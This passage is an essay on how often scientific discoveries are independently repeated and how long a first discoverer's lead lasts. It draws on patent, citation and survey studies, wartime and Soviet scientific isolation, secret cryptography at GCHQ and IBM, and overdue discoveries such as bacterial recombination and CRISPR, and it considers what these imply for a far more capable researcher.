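Potter found a rival of some kind for 105 of the inventions, or 55 per cent. In 72 of these, or 38 per cent of all the inventions, there was more than one success or near-success. In the other 33, the only rivals were people with an idea or a failed project. He found no rival for about 85 inventions. Stainless steel had seven independent discoverers in four countries. More than 30 people or teams in England and Scotland tried to build a mechanical reaper between 1786 and 1831, the year Cyrus McCormick first operated his in the United States.

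The share of inventions with rivals changed little from decade to decade and was similar for electrical, chemical, mechanical, electronic and medical inventions, although multiple successes may have become somewhat less common in the twentieth century. Potter thinks multiples are so common for two main reasons. The first is that when a new possibility such as electricity or steam power appears, many people see similar uses for it. The second is that large and obvious problems, such as rusting steel or lamps that set off explosions in mines, attract many inventors, who all work with the same materials and techniques.

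Potter acknowledges that he often had to make judgement calls. It was hard to decide whether inventors had worked independently, and he generally accepted what the literature reported. Less important inventions are mostly undocumented, so he could not easily run the same test on them. His count does not measure the years between successes, but it allows a rough calculation. If rivals' chances are constant and they stop work two years after someone else succeeds, they need a success rate of about 0.24 a year for 38 per cent of inventions to have a second success, which gives an average head start of four years. If they stop after five years, the average is about ten years, and if they stop after ten, it is about 21. The 38 per cent share is therefore consistent with an average head start of anything from a few years to a couple of decades, not including the time before rivals take up the problem.

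### Counts that cover a whole field

The economist Matt Clancy argues in *How common is independent discovery?* that lists of anecdotes prove only that independent discovery is possible. He therefore looked for studies that count how often it happens across all the work in a field, famous or not.

The sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed American academics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology in the spring of 1966. Clancy reports that 63 per cent of the 1,947 respondents said they had been scooped at least once. Kelly gives a similar total of 62 per cent of 1,718 scientists, with 46 per cent having lost a race once or twice and 16 per cent three or more times. Being scooped was common over a career, but the risk on each project can still be low. A scientist with a 2 per cent chance of being scooped on each of fifty projects has a 64 per cent chance of being scooped at least once.

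Hagstrom's question about current work is more useful. Only 1.2 per cent of respondents said someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If people are halfway through their projects on average, as Clancy assumes, about 2.5 per cent of projects get scooped before they finish.

Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied work from 1999 to 2017 in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Researchers normally deposit each finished model in the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it confidential until publication. Hill and Stein could therefore use these deposits, rather than anyone's memory, to see when two teams had been working on the same or a closely related protein. They found that 2.9 per cent of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. This is probably the best of the counts, because it includes almost every result in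 the field and dates the work before publication.

Painter and colleagues built a dictionary of technical words from evolutionary medicine papers published between 1991 and 2006, then searched papers from 2007 to 2011 for new ones. A new word often meant that someone had brought in a concept from another field. Of the 3,488 new words that were used again in a later year, 197, or 5.6 per cent, appeared in more than one paper in their first year. Some of those papers had the same author, so Clancy thinks the true share of independent introductions is nearer 2 or 3 per cent.

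Michaël Bikard, of the business school INSEAD, looked for pairs of papers that scientists often cite together inside the same brackets, on the theory that such pairs report the same finding. He found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database that then had 29.3 million biomedical papers, or about one pair for every 2,700 papers. The method misses most possible pairs because each paper needs at least five citations, and at least three of the papers that cite both must be available in full. If one paper in eighty met those conditions, there would be about three pairs for every 100 eligible papers, and fewer if more papers were eligible. Bikard writes in INSEAD Knowledge that his method relies on scientists sharing credit for simultaneous findings, which inventors generally do not do.

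Patents give the lowest figures. Until 2013, the United States granted a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else had applied first. When two parties claimed the same invention, the patent office began an *interference*, a proceeding to decide who had invented it first. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy calculates that, even if every decision involved a real case of independent invention, these cases amount to 0.02 per cent of the about 6.3 million successful applications from the corresponding years. This count surely misses many cases, since an inventor who sees that a rival is ahead may never apply.

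In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the legal scholar Mark Lemley considers simultaneous invention a serious problem for the theory behind patents. If the law is meant to encourage only inventions that others in the field could not have made, he argues, the United States should issue very few patents, certainly not 200,000 a year. His argument is hard to reconcile with the 0.02 per cent rate unless the interference figures miss most simultaneous inventions, or the well-known inventions are very different from the rest.

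The broadest attempt, by Li and colleagues, concluded instead that breakthroughs are typically multiple. Using citations among more than 40 million journal articles, they counted papers as multiples if each had independently displaced the same earlier paper, meaning roughly that later researchers cited the new paper instead of the older one. Two papers can replace the same predecessor without containing the same discovery, so this test is looser than Hill and Stein's. The measure they used, the disruption index, is also disputed. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026), a critique of another study based on the index, argues that citation patterns alone are not enough to identify scientific breakthroughs.

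### From shares to yearly chances

Clancy asked what would have happened if the discoverer had never published. Suppose a project takes one year and the researcher has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of being scooped in that time. If she abandons it and the chance $p$ that somebody else publishes the idea stays the same every year, the probability that nobody has published it after 20 years is $(1-p)^{20}$, which is 67 per cent if $p$ is 2 per cent and 54 per cent if $p$ is 3 per cent. If the project takes two years and the 2 to 3 per cent chance is spread over both, the probability rises to between 74 and 82 per cent.

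The result depends heavily on how long a rival has to appear in the data. In Hill and Stein's case this window may be much shorter than a year, since a team that learns of a published structure before finishing its own may stop. With a three-month window, a share of 2.9 per cent would imply a chance of about 11 per cent a year that a rival solves the protein, and only about a 10 per cent chance that it stays unsolved for 20 years. The average head start would be around eight years, compared with nearly seventy years if the window were two years.

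Clancy also uses patents to study rediscovery over a longer period. Cotropia and Schwartz studied 1.4 million US patents and found that examiners later cited about 14 per cent of them when rejecting a new application as not original enough. Many of those applications overlapped only partly with the earlier patent, and applicants could narrow them and try again. Clancy estimates that at most 57 per cent of the rejections permanently blocked the application, which gives a reinvention rate of at most 8 per cent over a decade, or 0.8 per cent a year. At that rate, 85 per cent of inventions would still not have been reinvented after 20 years.

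He doesn't put much weight on this figure. It could be too low, because many inventors search the existing patents, find their idea there, and never apply. It could be too high if some applicants had seen the earlier patent and were trying to get a slightly altered version past the examiner. Lück and colleagues found that when the patent office began publishing applications 18 months after filing, later applications that conflicted with pending ones fell by 5 to 15 per cent. So only a small share of the conflicts came from inventors who repeated work only because they could not have known about it.

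Clancy doubts two assumptions in his own calculation. The first is that the chance of rediscovery stays the same over time. It might rise as researchers fill in the surrounding knowledge and the missing idea becomes easier to see, or fall if they move on to other questions and don't return. Published records could provide an answer only where war or politics has kept scientific communities apart. The calculation also treats all ideas alike, which Clancy thinks matters a great deal.

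### Important ideas and ordinary ones

There is good evidence that important results attract more rivals. Hill and Stein used information available before anyone began work on a protein, such as whether it occurs in humans, to predict how many citations a paper about it would receive. Proteins with higher predicted citations attracted far more teams, and the most popular group of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on proteins with more than one discoverer averaged 26 citations over the next five years, compared with 17 for the others. In Hagstrom's survey, more frequently cited scientists were more likely to have lost a race. Simonton found that the most prominent scientists took part in the most multiples, and credited the physicist Lord Kelvin with 30 of them.

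Inventors report something similar. Nathan Myhrvold's company Intellectual Ventures brings people together to think up ideas it can patent. He told Kelly that, as far as the company knew, other people had also come up with about 20 per cent of its inventions. Jay Walker, who runs a similar laboratory, said that in a crowded field such as e-commerce, probably all of his laboratory's ideas for tools had occurred to somebody before.

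Clancy therefore tries a higher figure for important ideas. If the chance of someone else finding one is 10 per cent a year, the probability that nobody else has found it after 20 years falls to 12 per cent. The 10 per cent is illustrative, and none of the studies measured it. He concludes that the most important ideas have plenty of backup discoverers but the rest have few. If history ran again, he would expect the main body of science and technology to look much the same and the details to differ. Potter's much higher share of multiples among famous inventions fits the view that important ideas have more backup discoverers.

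Clancy thinks the ideas most at risk are those whose importance nobody sees until after the discovery. Few people are looking for them, so if one person gives up, it may be a very long time before somebody else finds the answer. Potter replies that his list includes inventions of this kind, such as electrical induction, and still has a high rate of multiples. He admits this is weak evidence, because he did not separate inventions that people expected to be important from those whose importance emerged later.

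An important result can also have few potential discoverers because it needs specialised tools. Whitty suggests that "big machinery" in mathematics, meaning long, difficult theories that only a small group can use, discourages simultaneous discovery. In 1977, Fiorini and Wilson conjectured that a certain kind of network must contain a triangle, and Fisk made the same conjecture at about the same time. Tom Fowler proved it 21 years later, in his 1998 doctoral thesis, using a theory that few people had mastered. Whitty thinks it was very unlikely that anyone else would have proved it that year. He expects computerised proof to reduce simultaneity even more.

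### Inevitability and the length of a lead

The table shows the chance of rediscovery and the average head start for several rates. It uses the constant chance in Clancy's calculation and assumes that the first discoverer keeps the result secret.

| Yearly chance that someone else finds it | Chance that someone else finds it within 20 years | Average head start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (Clancy's highest figure for patents) | 15% | 125 years |
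| 2% | 33% | 50 years |
| 3% | 46% | 33 years |
| 10% (his example for important ideas) | 88% | 10 years |
| 25% | 99.7% | 4 years |
| 50% | Almost 100% | 2 years |

If independent discoveries of the same result are common in a field, its discoveries are close to inevitable and the first discoverer's lead is short. Where they are rare, decades could pass before anyone else finds a result, but then it was not inevitable in any sense that would matter to people alive at the time.

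The argument against a superhuman lead works only if important discoveries belong near the bottom of the table. There is fairly strong evidence that they are rediscovered at higher rates than ordinary ones, but not that the rate is as high as 50 per cent a year. Famous near-ties do not establish a rate that high, because the recorded gaps would be short whatever the rate. At Clancy's 10 per cent, most of the important ideas would be rediscovered within 20 years, but a leader would still be ten years ahead on average.

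The evidence also weighs against expecting a superhuman researcher to gain a long lead on every kind of discovery. The results with the longest head starts are mostly ordinary papers and patents. The exceptions would be valuable results that nobody else had recognised or had the tools to reach.

All the rates in the table describe rivals who have already started looking. Hill and Stein counted teams that had chosen a protein and finished a model of it, and Hagstrom asked scientists about projects already under way. None of the counts include the years before a problem attracts anyone's attention.

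## Research done in isolation or in secret

Ordinary records of a discovery are little help in estimating how long rivals would have needed to make it themselves, because most rivals stop looking once it is published. A better test is to find two capable groups, one of which made a discovery while the other heard nothing about it. War, closed borders and official secrecy have occasionally created such groups.

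A long separation is a better test than a short one because slow rivals have time to fall visibly behind quick ones. If two groups stay apart for 20 years and the second finds each result at a rate of 0.5 a year, it finds nearly everything before contact resumes. At a rate of 0.05, it still lacks 37 per cent of the first group's results.

### Scientists cut off by the First World War

In 1914, war split the leading scientific nations into the Allies, chiefly Britain, France and later the United States, and the Central Powers, chiefly Germany and Austria-Hungary. After the war, Allied scientists organised a boycott of their former enemies that lasted until 1926. German scientists had won more than 40 per cent of the pre-war Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, so the Allies lost contact with some of the world's best researchers.

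Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured the split in several ways. Harvard's librarians stamped each issue of a journal when it arrived. Before the war, the German *Zeitschrift für Analytische Chemie* took about 26 days to reach them. It took about 500 days in 1917 and still took about 100 in the early 1920s. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918. Organisers shut Germans out of every international conference in 1919 and about half of those in 1924 and 1925.

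The study then examined the references in about 35,000 papers from 160 leading journals, counting only references to work from the preceding five years. After 1914, the share of references to the other camp's work fell by 0.22 relative to the share to work from the author's own country. The other camp's share had been about 0.26 before the war, so Iaria and his co-authors describe this as a fall of about 85 per cent.

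That figure is easy to misread, because a reference that moves from foreign work to home work counts twice, as a loss for the other camp and a gain for home. The same method gives a fall of 131 per cent for references to the most cited 1 per cent of research, though a single share cannot fall by more than 100 per cent. If the shares add up to one, the yearly estimates imply that the other camp's share fell from about 26 per cent before the war to about 7 per cent at its lowest, around the end of the war. From 1915 to 1930 as a whole, it was about half the pre-war level. The two camps had much less contact but were never completely cut off.

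Scientists probably did not know about the other side's newer papers. They went on citing its pre-war papers as before, which suggests they were not refusing to cite its work.

Iaria and colleagues compared the titles of papers to find out whether the two camps worked on the same things. Their method treats words as related if they tend to appear in similar titles. After 1914, the similarity between a paper's title and the closest titles from the other camp fell by about half a standard deviation, relative to its similarity to titles from home. It began to recover in the 1920s but did not return to its pre-war level until 1930. Leaving out chemistry, the field most involved in making weapons, hardly changed the result, and papers from neutral countries did not diverge from the rest in this way.

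Both camps started from the same published knowledge in 1914, but their research topics diverged within a few years. This is good evidence against a fixed order of discovery, which should have kept them working on much the same problems. It is weaker evidence about head starts, because titles show what people worked on rather than what they found. A camp that had turned to other topics might still have reached its rival's results a few years later, and the study did not count rediscoveries.

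The separation also slowed scientists down. American biochemists had relied heavily on German research, and after 1914 their output fell by about 30 per cent compared with that of American biologists, who had relied more on work done at home. Output fell most among the most productive scientists. A leader that stops publishing may therefore lengthen its head start in two ways, because its rivals must find its results for themselves and do so without the help of the papers it would have published along the way. This would matter little if the rivals had never depended on its work.

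### Soviet and American mathematics

Borjas and Doran's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* describes how Soviet controls on travel, letters and publication kept Soviet and Western mathematicians apart, to varying degrees, from 1922 to 1992. In 1936 a political campaign accused the mathematician Nikolai Luzin of saving his main results for foreign journals. From then on, Soviet mathematicians published almost entirely in Russian and in Soviet journals.

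American and Soviet mathematicians came to specialise in very different fields. In the late 1980s, Americans published about three times as many papers overall, but the Soviets published 1.4 papers for every American one in integral equations and only 0.06 in statistics. Part of the reason was that Soviet institutes had less money for fields that needed equipment. Borjas and Doran give more weight to the influence of particular people. Andrey Kolmogorov built a school at Moscow State University that attracted Vladimir Arnold, who founded the field of symplectic topology, while Americans continued to do little work in their subjects. John Milnor and Raoul Bott had a similar influence on the topology of manifolds in the United States, and the Soviet Union never produced anything comparable.

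When contact resumed around 1990, some Americans found that Soviet scientists had long been working on problems the Americans had been unable to solve. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. He then asked a Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. Diaconis expected that the two of them would now solve it together, so the Soviets had methods he lacked but not a finished solution.

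Linear programming, the mathematics of dividing limited resources among competing uses, is a clearer case of a missing result. Leonid Kantorovich published a method for it in Leningrad in 1939. George Dantzig, who did not know about it, developed his own method in the United States eight years later, in 1947. An English translation of Kantorovich's work did not appear until 1960. Stephen Cook in North America and Leonid Levin in the Soviet Union published independent proofs only two years apart, in 1971 and 1973, of the founding theorem about NP-complete problems, a class of computing problems that are all hard if any one of them is.

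American scientists sometimes missed Soviet results even after they had been published in English. In January 1962 NASA announced that one of its satellites had discovered a new radiation belt around the Earth. Soviet rockets had found the belt in 1959, and translated Soviet journals had reported it in 1960 and 1961. American societies had been translating Soviet journals since 1949, but mathematicians seem to have made little use of the translations. After 1990, the share of American mathematicians' citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled. Citations to Soviet papers written before 1990 also rose, to about 40 per cent above their earlier trend.

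Borjas and Doran found no surge in mathematics when contact between American and Soviet mathematicians resumed, as there might have been if each side had been missing many of the other's best results. They predicted from American mathematicians' earlier records that the Americans would publish 9,482 papers a year between 1992 and 1999. The Americans published 8,875 and Soviet émigrés in the United States added 371, for a total slightly below the prediction. Citations, measured over a longer period, were slightly above the prediction. Neither difference was statistically significant.

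These totals are a weaker measure of the value of Soviet mathematics than they seem, because paper counts mostly reflect the number of jobs when that number is fixed. The number of research posts in American mathematics departments barely changed, so newcomers pushed out people who would otherwise have published. Americans whose work overlapped most with Soviet research published about a thousand fewer papers a year than predicted.

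Clancy suggests that the effect may also be small because the most important ideas had already crossed the Iron Curtain, or because both sides had found them independently. He proposes taking the 100 most cited Soviet papers that had not reached the West and checking how many had an American equivalent. That would measure rediscovery much more directly than either isolation study does.

### Public-key encryption at GCHQ

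Secret agencies are more like a mind that does not publish than separated countries are, because they can read academic journals but academics can't read their reports. James Ellis, a mathematician at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, explained the reason for this secrecy in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*. He wrote that most scientists realise the value of their work by publishing it, whereas cryptography is most valuable when potential adversaries know as little as possible.

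Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. James Ellis doubted that this was necessary after reading about a wartime idea from Bell Telephone Laboratories. The receiver of a call would add noise to the line and then subtract it. An eavesdropper could not remove the noise, and the sender would not need a secret. In 1970 Ellis wrote two papers on what he called non-secret encryption, and GCHQ eventually released them (The Aperiodical, *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography*). According to Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (1998), Ellis proved that such a system could exist, but his version relied on large tables and was thoroughly impractical.

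Nobody at GCHQ could supply better mathematics for three years, as Singh, in *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, recounts. Then, in November 1973, Clifford Cocks found a way to do it. The receiver chooses two large prime numbers and publishes only their product, $N$. The sender turns a message, written as a number $C$, into

$$D = C^N \bmod N,$$

which is the remainder when $C^N$ is divided by $N$. Anyone who knows $N$ can do this, but undoing it requires the two primes, which are very hard to work out from $N$ if they are large enough. In 1974 Malcolm Williamson found a different method, which lets two people agree on a secret key while an eavesdropper listens to everything they send.

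Outside GCHQ, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed public-key cryptography in 1976, along with a method of agreeing on keys that was very similar to Williamson's. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised RSA, of which Cocks's formula is a special case. GCHQ did not disclose its own work until December 1997. According to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, Diffie and Hellman had known nothing about it, and Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepted the British claim to parallel invention. GCHQ's lead was about six years for the idea, four for RSA and two for key exchange.

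GCHQ did very little with public-key encryption. In December 1977, four years after Cocks's paper, Ellis wrote that the agency was considering applications, and that many people feared impostors would make the method unusable. When Diffie met Ellis in 1982, according to The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars*, Ellis told him "you did more with it than we did". Schneier thinks the agency never understood what it had. Armies hand out keys through the chain of command, and soldiers rarely need to exchange secrets with strangers, so the problems that public-key encryption solves for businesses did not occur to people protecting a military. Digital signatures, which let a receiver check who sent a message, did not occur to them either. The first military device to use public-key encryption, an American secure telephone called the STU-III, did not appear until the 1980s.

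Secrecy would have made GCHQ's lead in public-key encryption hard to exploit even if the agency had understood it better. The technique is most useful when strangers everywhere use the same published method, and GCHQ could not make that happen while keeping the method secret.

Secrecy also slowed the agency's own research. GCHQ took almost four years to get from Ellis's idea to Cocks's formula, while Rivest, Shamir and Adleman needed about a year after Diffie and Hellman published the same idea. Ellis could consult only his colleagues, whereas any mathematician who read Diffie and Hellman's paper could try to find a formula. A far more capable mind might not be slowed in this way if it could do the work of both Ellis and Cocks.

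Publication usually hides how close others were to the same discovery. If GCHQ had published Cocks's paper in 1973, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman would presumably have read it and worked on something else. Cocks's formula would then look like a singleton, and nobody could know that others were only four years behind.

### Differential cryptanalysis

The people who knew of differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers, kept it secret for much longer. The attacker obtains the encrypted versions of many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then examines how the encrypted versions in each pair differ. Any differences that appear more often than chance would predict reveal information about the key.

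IBM's cryptographers knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974, while they were designing the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. Don Coppersmith, a member of the design team, gave IBM's account in 1994. The team had chosen the cipher's substitution tables, which scramble small blocks of data, to resist the attack. After talking to the US National Security Agency (NSA), IBM decided not to explain the choice, because an explanation would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers and would have weakened the American advantage over other countries in cryptography. The journalist Steven Levy reports that the NSA apparently knew about the technique already.

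Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, working in Israel, published differential cryptanalysis in 1990, so IBM's lead over the public was about sixteen years. The NSA's may have been longer. Biham and Shamir found that DES was surprisingly resistant to the method. Even their improved attack of 1992 was impractical, because it needed the encrypted versions of about $2^{47}$, or 140 trillion, messages of the attacker's choosing. Ciphers whose designers had not known about differential cryptanalysis were much more vulnerable to it.

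IBM and the NSA used their knowledge of the attack to build a stronger cipher, and the NSA could also have used it to read messages that foreigners had encrypted with weaker ones. Whether it did is not public. Unlike public-key encryption, a method of attack is more useful when nobody else knows it, because people who learn of it can redesign their ciphers to resist it.

DES was public throughout this time, so anyone could study its substitution tables. In the 1970s, critics complained that the government would not explain the tables, and some suspected a hidden weakness. But nobody outside published the method behind the tables until 1990. Studying a finished product often helps rivals catch up, but in this case it did not reveal the idea behind the design.

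### How far the cases apply to a more capable mind

| Result | Found in secret | Found in public | Lead over the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 6 years |
| RSA | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | 4 years |
| Key exchange | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | About 16 years |

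A party that doesn't publish can keep an important result to itself for years, even if it is no cleverer than its rivals. But four results are far too few to estimate an average lead, and the three at GCHQ belong to one line of work. We also know only about results that someone disclosed. Agencies have less reason to keep a secret after outsiders have found it too, so results that no outsider has found are more likely to remain secret, and the known leads may be shorter than usual. However, secret results that outsiders matched within a few months would hardly be worth writing about, and leaving those out makes the known leads look longer.

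The leads also depended on how few academics studied cryptography in the early 1970s. If as many people had worked on ciphers then as do now, someone would probably have found differential cryptanalysis sooner. The table gives leads over the public only, but an intelligence agency's most important rivals are other agencies. Schneier notes that the NSA has sometimes claimed to have found public-key cryptography itself, and outsiders can't tell whether Soviet cryptographers had any of these results.

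In all these cases, the people on both sides had similar abilities and tools, so the cases give some idea of how long human experts take to find a result when nobody tells them about it. They don't show how much earlier a far more capable mind could have found it.

If rivals had the same chance of success every year, starting earlier would not lengthen the expected lead on a single result. But in cryptography, their chance clearly rose as computers spread and more academics took up the subject. Suppose Diffie and Hellman would have published in 1976 regardless of any secret work. A mind that worked out public-key encryption in 1960 would have been sixteen years ahead, compared with GCHQ's six, although it would have had to wait for computers that could make much use of it.

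## Discoveries that could have been made earlier

In 1946, Joshua Lederberg and Edward Tatum showed that the bacterium *Escherichia coli* can mix its genes with those of another cell, a process called recombination. Until then, nearly everyone had believed that bacteria reproduce only by splitting in two. Lederberg and Tatum had each come to the question independently before they worked on it together. Lederberg later reviewed the history with the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman, and they concluded in *Postmature scientific discovery* (Zuckerman and Lederberg, 1986) that the experiment had been technically feasible, in principle, by 1908.

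Two people took up the question at about the same time, decades after someone could first have answered it. Rivals of similar ability are likely to overlook the same things, but a far more capable researcher might notice them. If such a researcher had taken up the question in 1908, it could have had a head start of most of 38 years.

### Why discoveries come late

Zuckerman and Lederberg call a discovery *postmature* if scientists are surprised that nobody made it sooner. Scientists must also judge, looking back, that earlier methods would have been enough and that their predecessors could have understood the result and appreciated its implications.

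Bacterial recombination was discovered late mainly because few people thought there was anything to find. In the 1870s and 1880s, Ferdinand Cohn and Robert Koch persuaded bacteriologists that bacteria keep a fixed form and that apparent changes came from contaminated cultures. This belief helped make medical bacteriology a science, but it made experiments on variation disreputable. Geneticists preferred larger organisms whose offspring they could easily observe. Other discoveries come late because the people who could make them are busy with other work. Linus Pauling said he could have found the alpha helix, a common shape in proteins, eleven years sooner "after a few hours of work", but other problems had seemed more important.

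The 38-year figure is an upper limit. It rests on work from 1908 that used drug resistance to tell microbes apart, but the experimenter was not studying bacteria and got a negative result. In a 1987 letter from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a reader also reminded Zuckerman that two bacteriologists had looked for sex in bacteria in 1937, using methods much like Lederberg's, and failed.

Bad luck may explain some of that. With the techniques of 1946, only 5 per cent of *E. coli* strains show recombination, and Lederberg and Tatum happened to be using one that did. A researcher picking strains at random would have needed 14 for a 50 per cent chance of success and 59 for a 95 per cent chance. Someone who could test sixty strains at once would probably have succeeded in 1937, but only if they thought the question was worth that many experiments.

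### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, looked for discoveries whose pieces had already been published. He called them "undiscovered public knowledge". *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* explains that he meant knowledge split between fields whose researchers did not know about one another. His method starts with one set of papers that connects A with B and another that connects B with C. If no paper connects A with C, that link may be a new hypothesis.

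In 1986 Swanson applied this to Raynaud's syndrome, in which the blood supply to the fingers shuts down in the cold. Some papers reported that fish oil made blood less viscous, and others reported that Raynaud's patients had overly viscous blood. Neither set mentioned the other. Swanson put the two findings together and proposed that fish oil might help the patients.

Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah, three doctors at Albany Medical College, gave 32 patients with Raynaud's phenomenon either fish oil or olive oil without telling them which. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reported that the median time before an attack in the cold rose from 31 to 46.5 minutes after six weeks of fish oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came with another disease did not benefit. Swanson cited the trial as support for his method in a journal letter, *Verification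 of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989). However, one small trial is modest evidence, and the doctors apparently had the idea independently, at most about two years after Swanson.

The discovery delay was longer than that, but perhaps not by much. Kostoff (2008) pointed out in *Where is the Discovery in Literature-Based Discovery* that researchers had been writing about fish oil and blood clots since the late 1970s, and about fish oil and diseases of the peripheral blood vessels since the early 1980s. Doctors commonly count Raynaud's among those diseases. Counting from 1978, the delay was about eight years. But if the earlier papers already contained the idea, as Kostoff suspects, there was hardly any delay.

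Kostoff also checked discoveries that other researchers claimed to have made with automated versions of the method. One group proposed in 2004 that curcumin, a substance in turmeric, could treat multiple sclerosis and Crohn's disease, but other scientists had published evidence for both in 2002. Another group suggested insulin for Huntington's disease. A specialist told Kostoff that Huntington's patients have trouble releasing insulin, rather than the shortage seen in type 1 diabetes, and that there was no reason to expect injections to treat Huntington's. Experts may already have considered a missing link and rejected it, so a count of missing links would greatly overstate the number of overdue discoveries.

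Choosing the right link is also hard. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ranked candidate links for Raynaud's by the number of subjects each shared with the disease. Fish oil ranked 1,025th, and 1,512th on a second measure. Someone who tested the first list in order, one 17-week trial at a time, would have taken more than 300 years to reach fish oil. Swanson had better information. According to *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text*, he had Raynaud's syndrome himself, as well as migraines, the subject of his next hypothesis. A much more capable mind could shorten the delay only if it could tell the good candidates from the thousand others.

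### CRISPR

In 1987 Yoshizumi Ishino and his colleagues at Osaka University were sequencing a gene in *E. coli* when they noticed short stretches of DNA nearby that repeated at regular intervals. They did not know what the repeats were for. Biologists later named them CRISPR. In 2005 three groups independently reported that the sequences between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses and other invaders. Two years later, researchers at the food company Danisco showed that bacteria become resistant to a virus by storing pieces of its DNA between the repeats.

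In June 2012 the groups of Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier showed that the bacterial protein Cas9 cuts DNA at a chosen place when given a matching strand of RNA. Virginijus Šikšnys and his colleagues in Vilnius published closely similar work about two months later. By early 2013 several laboratories had edited the DNA of human cells. Ishino's paper describing the repeated DNA sequences now called CRISPR had appeared in 1987, 25 years before the Cas9 results.

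Some of those 25 years were unavoidable. In 1987 databases held few viral sequences to compare with the bacterial ones, and nobody sequenced the complete genome of a free-living bacterium until 1995. Ishino's bacterium was also poorly suited to studying CRISPR, because its system is almost inactive under ordinary laboratory conditions and cuts DNA with a group of proteins instead of the single protein that made editing simple.

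Even so, the Danisco experiment mainly involved infecting bacteria with a virus, growing the survivors and reading a short stretch of their DNA. Biologists could do all of that by about 1990, but they had no reason to try it. By the mid-1990s they also knew that cutting a chromosome at a chosen place makes a cell much more likely to accept a change there, so a protein that could cut wherever they wanted would have had an obvious use. The shortest reasonable estimate of the delay is four years, starting in 2008, when Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer showed that a CRISPR system targets DNA and pointed out that this could be useful, and ending in 2012, when researchers first had the tool.

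### The bicycle

The writer Jason Crawford (2019) asked why the bicycle, a simple machine that seems to need no science, was invented so late. The Venetian engineer Giovanni Fontana described a human-powered carriage in the early 1400s, and for centuries inventors kept designing four-wheeled vehicles, which were presumably too heavy to be practical. In 1817 Karl von Drais, a forest official in Baden, built a wooden machine with two wheels and iron tyres. The rider pushed it along with his feet and could reach 12 miles an hour. The earliest claimed addition of pedals was in 1839, and French makers were certainly selling bicycles with pedals in the 1860s. The first successful model with a chain appeared in 1885, and air-filled tyres followed in 1888.

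Crawford rejects some of the usual explanations for why the bicycle came so late. Early riders could use dirt roads, and roads improved only after bicycles became common, partly because cyclists demanded it. Horses cost more to keep than bicycles. IEEE Spectrum's *It Took the Bicycle 200 Years to Find Its Way* gives more weight to the roads and to the clumsiness of Drais's machine. Crawford thinks that better metalworking and air-filled tyres were probably necessary for a bicycle that would sell, though not for experiments. He suspects that nobody experimented earlier because societies had little wealth to spare for invention, and because it didn't occur to most people to invent things.

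The length of the delay therefore depends on which bicycle you mean. A wooden running machine may have been possible centuries before Drais. Pedals came between 22 and about 45 years after his machine, and no obvious technical obstacle explains the delay. A comfortable bicycle with a light chain and soft tyres may have come within a few years of the parts it needed.

It is harder to explain why no one invented the flying shuttle, a device for weaving faster, before John Kay did in 1733. Crawford quotes the historian Anton Howes, who says that Kay added only "some wood and some string" to a process that weavers had used for thousands of years. Kay used it for wool, which had been England's main industry since the Middle Ages, so there was plenty of demand. He gained little from it, because competitors copied the shuttle at once and angry weavers drove him to France.

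### Hindsight and Babbage's engine

All these dates depend on people who know the answer judging what others could have done without it. Zuckerman and Lederberg admit that calling a discovery late is "retrospective conjecture". Most apparent delays shrink once you account for the materials, instruments, demand and supporting knowledge that people lacked. Hero of Alexandria's steam-driven ball, from the first century, came many centuries before practical steam engines, but it turned with far too little force for heavy work. Drais built his machine from wood and iron, both ancient materials, but it reportedly also had brass bearings, which may have been essential to reduce friction.

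Building an old design can sometimes partly test whether it could have been made earlier. Between 1847 and 1849, the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed Difference Engine No. 2, a hand-cranked machine for calculating mathematical tables by repeated addition. He never built it, and many people later assumed that Victorian workshops could not have made the parts accurately enough. The Science Museum in London measured surviving parts of an earlier Babbage machine to find out how precisely his engineer had worked. It then made new parts to the same precision with modern machine tools, and corrected a few mistakes in the drawings. In 1991 the calculating section worked, giving results to 31 digits.

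The museum showed that the design was sound and that nineteenth-century precision was good enough to build it, but not that anyone in 1849 could have made thousands of parts to that standard at a reasonable price. The government had spent about £17,000 on Babbage's first engine, at a time when a steam locomotive cost around £800, and the engine was still unfinished when the government gave up on it in 1842. George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, had advised that the engine was worthless.

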